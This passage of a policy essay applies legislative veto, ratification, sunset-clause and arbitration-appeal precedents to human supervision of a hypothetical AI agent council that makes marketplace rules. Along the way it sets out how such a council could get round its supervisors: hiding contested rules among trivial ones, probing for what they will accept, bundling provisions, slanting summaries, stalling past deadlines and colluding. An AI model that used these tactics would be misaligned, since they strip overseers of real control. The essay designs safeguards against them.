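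Objections are rare, but the Council made two in 2019. In March it rejected a list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering, and in July it rejected rules on communication between vehicles and road equipment. The Commission issued a new money-laundering list in 2020, using a revised method. The new list omitted Saudi Arabia and four US territories, whose inclusion on the first list had provoked strong protests. Saudi Arabia had tightened its controls in the meantime, so the objection may not fully explain the change.

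### Does a rarely used veto change the rules?

Legislators may reject so few rules because they neglect their veto power, or because rule-makers anticipate a veto and avoid writing anything that would provoke one. Rejections would be rare in either case, so counting them cannot show which explanation is right. A better test is to find cases where the legislators' preferences or powers changed while the rule-maker's own aims stayed the same, and then check whether the rules changed too.

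Average rejection rates also understate the risk for contested rules. According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee, the government lost about 16% of the Lords votes held between 1997 and early 2016 on motions to stop an instrument. Ministers can ignore the veto when an instrument is routine, but a minister who expects a vote in the Lords has a reason to drop a provocative clause, especially since the House cannot remove the clause and pass the rest.

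The committee argued that the possibility of rejection shapes how officials draft instruments, though its best example is a late withdrawal rather than a change in drafting. In July 2015 the government withdrew an order to relax the ban on hunting with dogs, reportedly because it expected to lose the vote. Withdrawals are generally weak evidence of this influence, because ministers also withdraw instruments to correct mistakes. They withdrew seven in the part of the 2023–24 session that England covers and resubmitted six of them.

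The technical quality of instruments provides stronger evidence of adjustment. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks drafting and legality, not policy. Its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* covers 1,324 instruments from the 2024–26 session, of which the committee drew 138 to Parliament's attention. Only one of the 138 was a draft under the affirmative procedure, although affirmative instruments make up about a quarter of secondary legislation. Departments routinely show these drafts to the committee's lawyers before submitting them to Parliament. Officials evidently correct faults when a reviewer points them out early, but this does not show that they moderate policies to avoid a veto.

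In 1983, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran published the best-known attempt to test whether a legislature that rarely intervenes is neglecting an agency or the agency is anticipating its wishes. They studied the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had seldom intervened in its work before the late 1970s, and many observers concluded that nobody was supervising it. Weingast and Moran compared the commission's choice of cases with the voting records of the senators who oversaw it. The mix of cases changed when the senators' politics did, which suggests that the commission had been following its overseers' preferences even when they seldom intervened. Terry Moe objected in 1987 that the study overlooked other influences, including the president, who appoints the commissioners. The study also covered congressional influence in general, so it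 cannot isolate the effect of a veto.

The commission's rule on used cars gives a more direct test, because Congress vetoed it shortly before the Supreme Court abolished that kind of veto. The 1981 rule required dealers to tell buyers about defects they knew of. Congress rejected it in 1982, and the courts then held the rejection invalid. The commission could have insisted on the original rule, but in 1984 it issued a weaker one that did not require dealers to disclose known defects. It may have feared Congress, which still controlled its budget and could pass a law against the rule. However, President Reagan had appointed a new chairman who favoured lighter regulation, so the commission might have weakened the rule anyway.

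Rule-makers can also respond to a veto by changing when they act or which procedure they use. In spring 2024, US agencies hurried to finish major rules before the period that a new Congress could review under the Congressional Review Act. In Britain, the Constitution Committee found that successive governments had put more matters of policy and principle into statutory instruments, which receive less scrutiny than bills and which Parliament cannot amend.

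Legislators may also hold back from vetoing rules for fear of losing the power to do so. In October 2015 the Lords refused to consider regulations containing £4.4 billion of cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes, until the government met certain conditions. The government dropped the cuts a month later. It also commissioned a review from Lord Strathclyde, a former leader of the House, who recommended a law to let the Commons override the Lords on statutory instruments. The government did not enact it, but members of the Lords had learned that they could lose their veto if they used it successfully.

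None of this evidence is conclusive, but it suggests that rule-makers anticipate a veto where opponents can force a vote and losing it would hurt the rule-maker. The Lords often meet both conditions. The Commons usually fails the first, because the government controls the timetable. Congress can force a vote at any time, but the president will protect the agency for most of the presidential term, so the American veto has almost no effect in those years.

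### What carries over to rules made by agents

The agent council in the hypothetical marketplace makes 200 rule changes a week, about eleven times as many as the British ministers' 18. That is 10,400 a year, while the whole US federal government has submitted about 3,100 rules a year to Congress. A marketplace rule may be a single line, so the comparison exaggerates the reading involved. Still, the supervisors would need a way to choose which changes to debate. The Lords has used a committee for this since 2003. By 2015 the committee had examined 11,603 instruments and drawn the House's attention to 718, or about 6%. The same share of the council's changes would be 12 a week, which the supervisors could manage to debate, but somebody would still have to read all 200 to find them.

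Legislatures can add capacity to review rules only slowly. Hansard's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026) records that in April 2026 a Lords committee proposed an extra weekly sitting of up to three hours for delegated legislation. A council of agents could double its output in a day if its operator bought more computing power. Its supervisors would therefore need to cap how many changes can await review at once. No legislature in these examples imposes such a cap on its rule-makers.

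The council's speed causes most trouble when a rule takes effect before the veto period ends, as under Britain's negative procedure. During a 40-day period the council would make more than 1,100 further changes. Some would build on the original rule, so supervisors who rejected it would also have to repair those changes. The EU avoids this because a delegated act normally has no effect until the objection period is over. Agents also work at night and at weekends, so the period should count only the hours when supervisors are on duty, just as the British count stops during long recesses. The council should have no control over the supervisors' timetable, because the British government's control of the Commons timetable has allowed it to prevent votes.

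The limits of the Congressional Review Act suggest that the supervisors' veto over the council's rules also has to cover any line of dispute panel rulings that has the effect of a rule. Otherwise, the supervisors could reject a rule that late delivery cancels payment, for example, and the panel could still decide every such dispute that way.

The rule-maker's motive is the hardest part to reproduce. Ministers want to keep their posts, and NASA depended on the committees for money, so it complied with a veto that had no legal force. An AI agent has no career to protect and may not depend on a budget. The marketplace's owners would have to create a consequence, for instance by narrowing the council's remit after repeated vetoes or replacing the model that runs it. The EU power to revoke a delegation is the nearest precedent.

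Agents that adapt to such a penalty might write rules that humans would approve after careful reading, or they might write rules whose harmful effects humans are likely to miss. In Rehm's fishery simulation, language models voted for a delayed expulsion far more often than for an immediate one. This gives some reason to worry about the second outcome, although no human voted in the simulation and nobody penalised the drafters. A council that learned from human vetoes could discover a similar weakness in its supervisors, who would veto fewer rules whether the rules had improved or the drafting had become more evasive. To find out which had happened, the supervisors would have to read the full text of a random sample of the rules they had let through and trace their later effects.

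## Human approval and veto of agent-made rules

The marketplace's supervisors can review a sample of past rules to see how well their vetoes work, but this doesn't determine what happens to a new rule that nobody has read. That rule waits if it needs their ratification, but takes effect if they only have a veto. Both procedures would let through the same rules if the supervisors read every proposal on time, so the choice between them matters when the supervisors don't respond.

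### What a backlog does

Suppose disputes leave the supervisors time to read only 150 of the council's 200 weekly rule changes, oldest first. Under ratification, the queue grows by 50 a week. After a year, 2,600 changes are waiting, and a new one waits about 17 weeks for a decision. Under a veto with a 14-day deadline, the supervisors read every change in time for the first eight weeks, though they come closer to the deadline each week. From then on, 50 changes a week take effect unread. By the end of the year, the marketplace has about 2,200 changes in force that no human has read.

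A backlog can do harm under ratification or a veto, but supervisors can overlook it more easily under a veto. If the council proposes to close a loophole that lets sellers bill twice, buyers keep paying double under ratification until a supervisor reaches the proposal. If the council opens such a loophole by mistake and supervisors miss their chance to veto it, buyers pay double until somebody traces the cause. Owners waiting for a rule know about it and will press for a decision, but people harmed by an unread rule may not know it exists. That pressure alerts supervisors to a backlog under ratification, but it also rewards those who approve quickly.

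A council could also exploit a veto deadline by submitting a contested rule among several hundred trivial ones. Under ratification, submitting that many rules would delay the council's rules, including the one it most wants. Ratification therefore suits rules that would do more harm if wrong than if late, such as a new ground for expelling sellers, while a veto suits small changes that humans can easily reverse.

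### A bank that approves every rule

At least one bank already has its staff approve rules drafted by an AI agent. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large international bank with an agent that looks for new kinds of fraud. The agent runs continuously on top of systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses its severity, analyses the context and drafts a detection rule. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect.

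The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, and the Financial Stability Board attributes part of the drop to the agent. Analysts cannot check millions of daily payments individually, but once they approve a rule, software can apply it to every payment.

The fall in losses does not show what the approval step contributed, because other changes at the bank or among fraudsters could explain some of the decline. The Financial Stability Board gives no figures for how many rules the agent proposed, how many the analysts rejected or how long their reviews took. From its description, the analysts could have rejected a fifth of the proposals or none. It is also unclear whether they must approve the agent's updates to existing rules.

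GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* cites the case as proof that performance can improve when proposal is separated from authorisation. The case does support that claim, but nobody compared the bank with a similar one that let its agent act alone. GOLDAi has a prototype authorisation system for banks, and its founder has a patent pending on parts of such a system. Her working paper, submitted with the response, sets a stricter test for human approval than the case study can meet. Under that test, a reviewer provides an independent check only if they have delegated authority, receive the relevant evidence, follow a defined process and leave a record that others can review.

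Approving every rule is the most hands-on of the six forms of oversight that the Financial Stability Board lists, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The board suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that in its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A marketplace could use such triggers to decide which of the council's rules need ratification and which take effect unless vetoed within a set period.

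The timing of approval matters more when a rule spreads widely. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes a design called NetX, which nobody has yet shown working at scale. NetX responds to a violation in four steps. First, the system classifies the conduct against its charter. Second, enforcement agents gather the audit records and a rule-making institution sanctions the offender. Third, a political institution updates the rules for the whole network. Fourth, software takes the offender's deposit and suspends its payments. If humans reject an amendment before the third step distributes it, the only loss is the delay. If they reject it afterwards, they have to withdraw it from every connected business and return any money that software took under it.

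The bank has an easier task than the marketplace or a network like NetX. Its analysts and its agent pursue the same goal, and a bad rule soon shows up as fraud losses or complaints about blocked cards. A council that makes rules for buyers and sellers may have different goals from its supervisors, and it chooses what to show them.

### The advantage of writing the proposal

Political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this advantage in 1978. They had in mind school budget votes, in which the school board proposes a figure that residents can accept or reject but not change. If residents reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance, called the reversion point.

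Suppose the marketplace's council proposes a limit on how much an agent may spend on one purchase without asking its owner. The supervisors want $50, and the further the limit is from that in either direction, the less they like it. The agents want $90. The current limit is $20, and it stays if the supervisors reject the proposal.

The supervisors will accept any limit from $20 to $80, because each is at least as close to $50 as $20 is. The council therefore proposes $80. The veto has kept the limit below the council's ideal of $90, but $80 is as far from $50 as $20 was, so the supervisors are no better off than under the old rule and the agents get the whole benefit of the change. In general, if the reversion point r is below $50, the council can get $100 − r or $90, whichever is lower.

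| Limit if humans reject the proposal | Limits humans would accept | Limit the agents obtain |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 to $100 | $90 |
| $20 | $20 to $80 | $80 |
| $45 | $45 to $55 | $55 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $80 | $20 to $80 | $80 |

A limit of $0 would halt trade because agents would have to ask their owners about every purchase. The supervisors would prefer $90 to that, so the agents get exactly what they want even though the humans can veto the proposal and understand it perfectly. If the reversion point, the limit that applies after a veto, were $45 instead, the agents could get only $55. A sensible reversion point can therefore protect humans better than the veto does, and the council must have no way to make it worse. A council could do so, for instance, by waiting to propose a new limit until the day before the old one expires, when the supervisors would have to choose between $90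 and a standstill.

The last row of the table shows the case where the council has won once and its $80 limit has become the new reversion point. The supervisors cannot then use their veto to return to $50, because a veto only stops changes and the agents have no reason to propose a lower limit. Supervisors who want to reverse an earlier mistake need the power to repeal a rule or propose one themselves.

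The model assumes that the council knows what the supervisors will accept. If it were unsure whether they wanted $50 or $40, it might propose $60 to be safe, since that is the most that supervisors with an ideal of $40 would accept over $20. But an AI council could find the supervisors' limit with little effort by proposing $90, then $85, then $80. A ban on resubmitting similar rules for some months, a temporary version of the open-ended ban in the Congressional Review Act, would discourage this by making the council wait after each failed attempt. The supervisors could also reject $80 to show that they will hold out for a better offer, provided that $20 is tolerable for the marketplace in the meantime.

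### When the humans know less than the agents

The agenda-setter model assumes that the supervisors have full knowledge of each proposal, but Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 model of formal and real authority does not. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to workplaces that use AI, and finds that only 14 of 120 papers in a systematic review had direct evidence on who holds decision authority. Applications of the model to AI agents therefore rest more on theory than on measurement.

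In the model, a superior and a subordinate investigate several possible projects, some of them disastrous. The superior learns each project's value with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because a random choice is too risky. The subordinate therefore has effective control with probability (1 − E)e.

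Suppose a human supervisor can legally refuse any proposed rule but is informed about a given rule with probability 0.05, while an AI council is informed with probability 0.95. The council controls the outcome in 0.95 × 0.95 of cases, or about 90%. The supervisor makes an informed choice in 5%, and in the remaining 5% or so neither knows enough to act.

E falls when supervisors have more rule changes to review than they have time to understand. Suppose the marketplace's supervisors have 200 hours a week for rule changes and need an hour to understand each one. They can understand 200 changes a week, and they approve any others on trust. The council is still informed about 95% of its rules.

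| Rule changes per week | Share the supervisors understand (E) | Share the council effectively controls |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 400 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 76% |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 90% |

Spreading the hours evenly could make matters worse, since supervisors who spend three minutes on each of 4,000 rules may understand none of them. They could also refuse to approve any rule they had not understood. This would preserve their control but bring back the backlog, and they could not keep refusing for long if the reversion point is ruinous.

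Control by the agents does harm only when the council's preferred rule differs from the one an informed supervisor would choose. Let α be the probability that the two match. With E at 0.05 and α at 0.9, about 9% of all decisions give the council a rule that the supervisor would not have chosen. With α at 0.5, the figure is 45%.

Trust can also reduce how much supervisors read. If the best rule is worth B to them and any other rule is worth nothing, their expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB, before counting the effort of reading. Becoming informed about a rule they would otherwise approve on trust therefore adds B(1 − eα). With e at 0.95, that gain is 0.53B if α is 0.5, but only 0.15B if α is 0.9. Supervisors who believe that the council shares their aims therefore have good reason to spend their time elsewhere. If an update to the underlying AI model then changed the council's aims, they would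 be slow to notice, even if fatigue had not yet weakened their reviews.

Aghion and Tirole also argued that a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find good projects, so a superior may gain by supervising less closely. An AI council may not lose motivation in this way, in which case humans can overrule it more freely than they could a human committee.

### Bundled rules

A council can get an unwelcome rule approved by attaching it to a welcome one. Suppose the supervisors value the repair of a payment fault at +10 and a shorter period for refund claims at −7. If they could vote on each separately, they would approve the repair, reject the shorter period and gain 10. If the council combines them, the package is worth +3, so the supervisors are better off accepting it than leaving the fault in place. The council can attach more to a repair that is more urgent. British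 legislators face the same choice when they vote on a statutory instrument that they cannot amend.

Line-item rejection would let the supervisors strike out the refund provision and keep the repair. Many American governors have a similar power over spending bills. In 2023, Wisconsin's governor deleted a few words and digits from a budget so that a school funding increase meant to cover two years would last until 2425. The state's supreme court upheld the change in 2025. To prevent supervisors from rewriting rules this way, the marketplace could allow them to strike out only whole provisions.

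Some provisions also depend on each other. If a rule raises refunds and introduces a fee to pay for them, supervisors who strike out the fee leave the refunds unfunded. The council could label provisions that must be approved or rejected together and explain why, and the supervisors would vote on each group. Since the council would gain by labelling everything as connected, someone outside it would have to test a few of these claims by running the rule with a provision removed.

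### Counter-proposals

Line-item rejection does not help with the $80 spending limit, because a single number has no parts to strike out. The supervisors would need the right to replace it with $50. If they could do so freely, they would get $50 regardless of the reversion point.

Writing a rule takes time, but the right to write one can help the supervisors even if they seldom use it. Suppose their ideal limit is $50, and they dislike preparing a counter-proposal as much as they dislike a limit $10 away from that ideal. They would then accept any limit up to $60 and write their own if the council asked for more. A council that knew this would propose $60 instead of $80, and the supervisors would not have to write anything. This works only while the council believes the supervisors have the time and skill to write their own rule.

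Supervisors could instead ask the council for several options, which would save them the drafting. But the council could still steer the decision by offering only $80, $85 and $90. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that in research teams of humans and AI systems, whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. A list of options is therefore useful only if the supervisors can require it to include particular ones, such as the current limit and a figure of their own.

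The marketplace could also pay a second group of agents to draft competing rules. If each group gained whenever the supervisors chose its draft, the second group would have reason to answer the first group's proposal of $80 with $70, and the first would have reason to reply with $60. Competition would bring the limit closer to $50 without humans having to draft rules. The two groups could defeat the arrangement by colluding, as sellers did in the simulations described earlier. Groups that run on the same AI model might settle on $80 without needing to communicate.

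### Who writes the summary

Line-item rejection and counter-proposals help only if the supervisors know what a rule does. If they rely on the council's summary, the council controls both what they vote on and what they learn about it. The mislabelled lottery law in Rehm's fishery is an example of this danger.

Supervisors could instead have people or software independent of the council summarize each rule from its full text and run it on past transactions. If this cut the time needed to understand a rule from an hour to 15 minutes, then at 4,000 rules a week, E would rise from 0.05 to 0.20, and the share of rules that the council controls would fall from 90% to 76%. A summary by the council might save as much time, but supervisors could not count a rule as understood if the council had left out the part they would have objected to.

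Independent summaries can also contain mistakes, and a summarising agent built on the council's model may miss the same delayed effects as the council. Zheng and colleagues add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably helped humans and AI perform better together. In their framework, approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation.

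A veto period needs to stop running when a supervisor uses the right to ask for further checks, and start again only once the supervisor has received the evidence. Otherwise, the council could answer slowly until the deadline passed and the rule took effect. Ratification doesn't have this problem, because a council that answers slowly delays its own rule.

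## Sunset clauses: rules that expire unless humans renew them

Ratification and veto give the marketplace's supervisors one chance to stop a rule. After that, it stays in force until somebody repeals it, and a council that likes the rule won't propose repeal. Under a sunset clause, the rule ends on a set date unless the supervisors vote to keep it, so its opponents don't have to get it repealed.

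In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if legislators do nothing, since they can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. This default matters because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Alexander Hamilton similarly defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, arguing that legislators would have to debate the need for an army at least every two years and that opponents could use the debate to warn the public.

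### What expires

A sunset clause can end a single rule, a power to make rules, or the body that makes them. A 2025 US executive order applies expiry dates to single rules. According to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025), the order directs agencies to make existing covered regulations expire after one year and new ones within five years. Agencies can extend a regulation any number of times, by up to five years each time, after taking public comments.

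If the council's power to make delivery rules expires, its charter has to determine whether existing rules stay in force. If they do, the expiry only prevents new ones. If the council's whole mandate expires, someone also has to take over its work.

Designs for AI agents mostly put expiry dates on permissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one for every permission an agent holds. An agent that passes a permission to a helper can make it expire sooner but not later, and keeping any permission past its expiry date requires a logged renewal. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an owner give an agent standing authority, which software then uses to issue a short-lived permission for each task without asking the owner again. The short lifespan limits the damage from a stolen permission, but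 a human makes a decision only when the standing authority comes up for renewal.

Events can also trigger expiry. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aviation certification, proposes that AI governance documents state which events end their validity, the longest they can go without review, and who must start the review. It reports that no current AI governance instrument does all three. For the marketplace, replacing the AI model that runs the council is an obvious trigger, because the supervisors granted the council its powers based on the old model's behaviour.

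### How renewals pile up

Suppose every rule in the marketplace lasts one year and the supervisors renew all of them. With 200 new rules made each week, and renewed rules coming up again every year, the supervisors would face 200 renewals a week in the second year, 400 in the third and 600 in the fourth. At an hour per decision, the renewals and new rules in the fourth year would take 800 of the supervisors' 840 weekly hours, leaving 40 hours for 70,000 disputes. In the fifth year, the rules alone would need 1,000 hours a week.

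The workload stops growing if the supervisors let enough rules lapse. If they renew a share p of the expiring rules, the number that come up for renewal each week settles at 200/(1 − p), which is 400 if they renew half and 1,000 if they renew 80%. To fit new rules and renewals into 840 hours, they would have to let about 31% of expiring rules lapse, which would still leave no time for disputes.

| Arrangement | Renewals a week, second year | Fourth year | Tenth year |
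|---|---|---|---|
| One-year lives, supervisors renew everything | 200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| One-year lives, supervisors renew half | 200 | 350 | About 400 |
| Five-year lives, supervisors renew everything | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One-year lives, at most 10,400 rules in force | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Five-year terms postpone the work of renewing rules, but a bad rule can then last that long, and the council will have made 52,000 rules before the first one expires. Gersen also expects interest groups to treat a law with a distant expiry date as permanent.

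The supervisors could instead sort the rules into 52 subjects and let the rules in one subject expire each week. Reading all the refund rules together, for example, would expose conflicts and duplicates that are hard to see one rule at a time. By the fourth year, however, each subject would contain at least 600 rules. If the supervisors spent 100 hours on a subject, they would have at most ten minutes per rule. They would also need to be able to reject individual rules, or a bad rule could be renewed along with the useful ones in its subject.

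A cap on the number of rules in force is the most reliable way to limit the load. If the cap were 10,400, which is one year's output, then from the second year onwards the council could add a rule only when another lapsed or was repealed. A cap of 2,600 would reduce renewals to 50 a week. The council would have to decide which rules it needed least, which it is well placed to do. It might merge ten rules into one long one, so the cap would also have to cover the total length of the rulebook.

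*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes limiting periodic review of US regulations to economically significant ones so that review stays feasible. If the supervisors put expiry dates on only 5% of new rules, they would face 30 renewals a week in the fourth year instead of 600. The other 95% would accumulate without review, and some would become important later.

Expiry dates that come too often can defeat their purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who must keep reauthorising an agent tire and give it broad, lasting approvals, while agents that rarely need reauthorisation keep powers they should have lost. In the marketplace, the equivalent of a lasting approval would be a vote to renew everything due that month.

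### Sunset reviews in American states

Starting in 1976, many US states passed laws to end agencies or regulations unless legislators renewed them after a review. Gersen reports that the practice soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. A table from the Mercatus Center lists 33 states that still had some form of sunset law in 2010, but only ten of them had comprehensive review. Florida, one of the ten, repealed its law in 2011.

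Texas has kept its reviews going since 1977. In 2008 its 12-member commission was reviewing more than 150 agencies on a 12-year cycle (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, 2008). Most agencies under review cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, which led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright and to merge or transfer another 54. About one review in six therefore ended an agency or programme or moved its work elsewhere. The marketplace's supervisors would face 603 renewals in about three weeks of the second year.

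The reviews have changed many of the agencies that survived. Legislators have enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. After a review in 2018–19, they cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. Those alcohol laws had barely changed since 1935, so earlier reviews had apparently left them alone. The commission's work has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, by its own estimate.

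An expiry date also gives bargaining power to anyone who can hold up the renewal. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favours smaller government, complains that special interests use "must pass" renewal bills to enlarge agencies. In 2017 the legislature went home without renewing several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. The governor called a special session, and the expiring agencies were the key reason, according to the Texas Comptroller's *The Texas Sunset Review Process*. In 2025 legislators abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, which they could do because a separate law moved the lottery to an existing department.

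Two statistical studies of the states give sunset laws some support. One, by Ryan Quandt and a co-author, compared states from 1963 to 2022, according to *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* from the Cicero Institute, which promotes regulatory reform and employs Quandt. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports the most consistent gains where whole agencies expired. Expiry dates on rules helped only where legislators had to review each rule and the rule lapsed if they did nothing. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". The other study, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, found sunset provisions the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation, which does not necessarily improve it.

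### Renewing surveillance powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set about half of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After a three-month extension and an intense debate, it renewed most of them in March 2006. Congress later renewed one of them, a power to demand business records, while the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of the bulk collection only in 2013. In 2015 Congress let the power lapse briefly, then passed a law that ended the collection. Legislators could have ended it at earlier renewals, but many of them did not know how the agency was using the power.

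Gersen argues that temporary laws suit new risks, because legislators can respond to public alarm at once and decide again when they know more. His case study covers the PATRIOT Act and a 2002 law under which the federal government shared insurers' losses from terrorism. When Congress first renewed the insurance law, it raised the level of losses at which federal help began, but Gersen concludes that many of the expected benefits went "largely unrealized". In theory, lobbyists who must return for a renewal have reason to be honest. But insurers told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure and did not stress that they had long needed government help with natural disasters too.

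Kysar (2011) goes further and doubts that sunset clauses tend to give legislators better information. The marketplace would have the same problem if the council supplied the evidence for renewing its own rules. The supervisors would need an independent record of each rule's effects, which they could start keeping the day the rule took effect.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies can intercept the calls and messages of foreigners overseas without a warrant, and they also pick up messages from Americans in contact with them. Congress had renewed it regularly since 2008. Since 2024 the law has required sign-off, written justifications and records when officials search the data for Americans' communications. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court that oversees the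 programme reportedly found in March 2026 that some search filters bypassed those requirements.

The 2026 renewal deadline for the surveillance power led to bargaining over unrelated issues. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that Congress extended the power by ten days in April after an attempt at a five-year renewal failed. The House then passed a renewal until 2029 that also banned a central bank digital currency, but the Senate refused to take it up. Democrats opposed a further extension because they distrusted the president's choice of acting intelligence director, and the power lapsed on 12 June. The president later tied renewal to his elections bill.

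### Naming a fallback in advance

A lapse can do more harm than the rule it removes. Suppose the marketplace holds each buyer's payment until delivery, and that rule expires on a Friday night because the supervisors are behind with renewals. Dishonest sellers' agents could take payment all weekend and deliver nothing. Supervisors who fear a lapse like this will renew every rule without reading it, and the expiry date will no longer give them any control. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of law-making in which renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that returns after expiry, rather than on the temporary policy.

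The marketplace could avoid a ruinous lapse by naming a fallback rule for each subject in advance. For payments, the fallback might hold the money for seven days after the promised delivery date. A fallback can be cruder than the council's rule, as long as the marketplace can operate under it for some weeks. Humans would have to write or approve the fallbacks, and the council must not be able to change them. Reviewing 52 fallbacks once a year, at ten hours each, would take 520 hours, or ten a week.

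A fallback also lets the supervisors reverse an earlier concession, which a veto cannot do. If the $80 spending limit in the earlier example expired and the fallback were $45, the council could get no more than $55 at renewal.

Section 702 also had a fallback. The law lets collection continue until the court's annual authorisation ends in March 2027 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Senator Chuck Grassley warned that litigation could still interrupt collection (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*), but by November the director of national intelligence reported no substantial decline (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). However, the fallback preserved almost the whole power for nine months, which reduced the pressure to agree on reforms, and Congress had still not renewed the law. A better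 fallback for the marketplace would be safe for its users but less attractive to the council than a rule the supervisors would approve, so that the council has a reason to submit its renewals early and with good evidence.

Agents could exploit even a short switch to a fallback. If a refund rule expires at midnight and the supervisors renew it at eight, the panel decides about 3,300 disputes in between, and agents that expect to do better under the fallback will file theirs during those hours. The supervisors could prevent this by judging each deal under the rule in force when the parties made it, and by having rules expire only during working hours. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800 similarly let officials complete cases that were already under way when it expired. A lapse may also change less than the supervisors expect. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can keep affecting behaviour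 after they expire.

When a whole mandate expires, the fallback has to be more elaborate. If the council's mandate lapsed, its rules could stay frozen while the supervisors made urgent changes themselves. But 140,000 cases would pile up within two weeks if the dispute panel's mandate lapsed. The supervisors could credibly refuse to renew the panel only if they had a replacement ready, preferably one that runs on a different model and has already decided a sample of real disputes.

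## Appeals from agent arbitration to human courts

Refusing to renew the dispute panel's mandate stops all its work at once, but does not help a business that has lost a single case. Suppose a bookkeeping firm sells its services through the marketplace, and a buyer's agent complains that a report arrived late. The agent panel orders the firm to refund $4,000 and suspends it for 90 days. The firm says the report was on time and that the panel misread the deadline, which the contract set in another time zone.

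When an agent arbitrates a contract dispute on a marketplace, a firm that disagrees with the ruling can ask the marketplace's human supervisors to review it, and then go to court. The supervisors can compare the contract with the delivery record and change the result. A judge usually can't correct even an obvious mistake, because courts in most countries check whether arbitrators acted properly, not whether they were right.

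### Review inside the marketplace

The NetX design in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* would give a panel of three humans a 72-hour mandate to deal with a dispute. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, illustrates the system with a hypothetical securities settlement across several currencies, so it offers no evidence on how many disputes would reach the panel or whether 72 hours would be enough.

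A marketplace that adopted the 72-hour limit would have to decide what happens when the human panel misses it. If the agents' ruling then becomes final, a backlog of appeals leaves the decision with the agents, as a missed veto deadline does. If the ruling lapses instead, a party that lost before the agents has a reason to delay the panel.

Ruan proposes a registry of precedents alongside the appeals procedure and the human panel. The bookkeeping firm could use one to show that the agents had read the same time-zone clause differently a week earlier. Ruan and Zhang address forged decisions, which could let an agent overrule the humans by impersonating one of them. In their prototype, a human adjudicator signs every override with a private key that the website never receives, so someone who hijacks the adjudicator's login session cannot issue rulings in the adjudicator's name.

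### What a court can examine

In an appeal on the merits, a court decides whether the arbitration award was right and can replace it. A court asked to set aside an award, which American lawyers call vacatur, checks only for a short list of defects. If it finds one, it annuls the award without deciding the dispute, and the parties may have to arbitrate again.

Section 10 of the US Federal Arbitration Act lists four grounds for setting aside an arbitration award: a party obtained the award by corruption or fraud; an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt; the arbitrators seriously mishandled the hearing, for example by refusing to hear important evidence; or they exceeded their powers or failed to make a definite award. These grounds do not include misreading a deadline.

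In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to these grounds by contract under the Federal Arbitration Act. A landlord and its tenant, disputing who should pay to clean up a contaminated site in Oregon, had agreed to arbitrate and to let a court overturn the award if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The Court left open whether state law could allow broader review, and California's supreme court decided later that year that parties could agree to review for legal error under that state's law. A marketplace charter may therefore promise "an appeal to the courts" that an American federal court will not provide.

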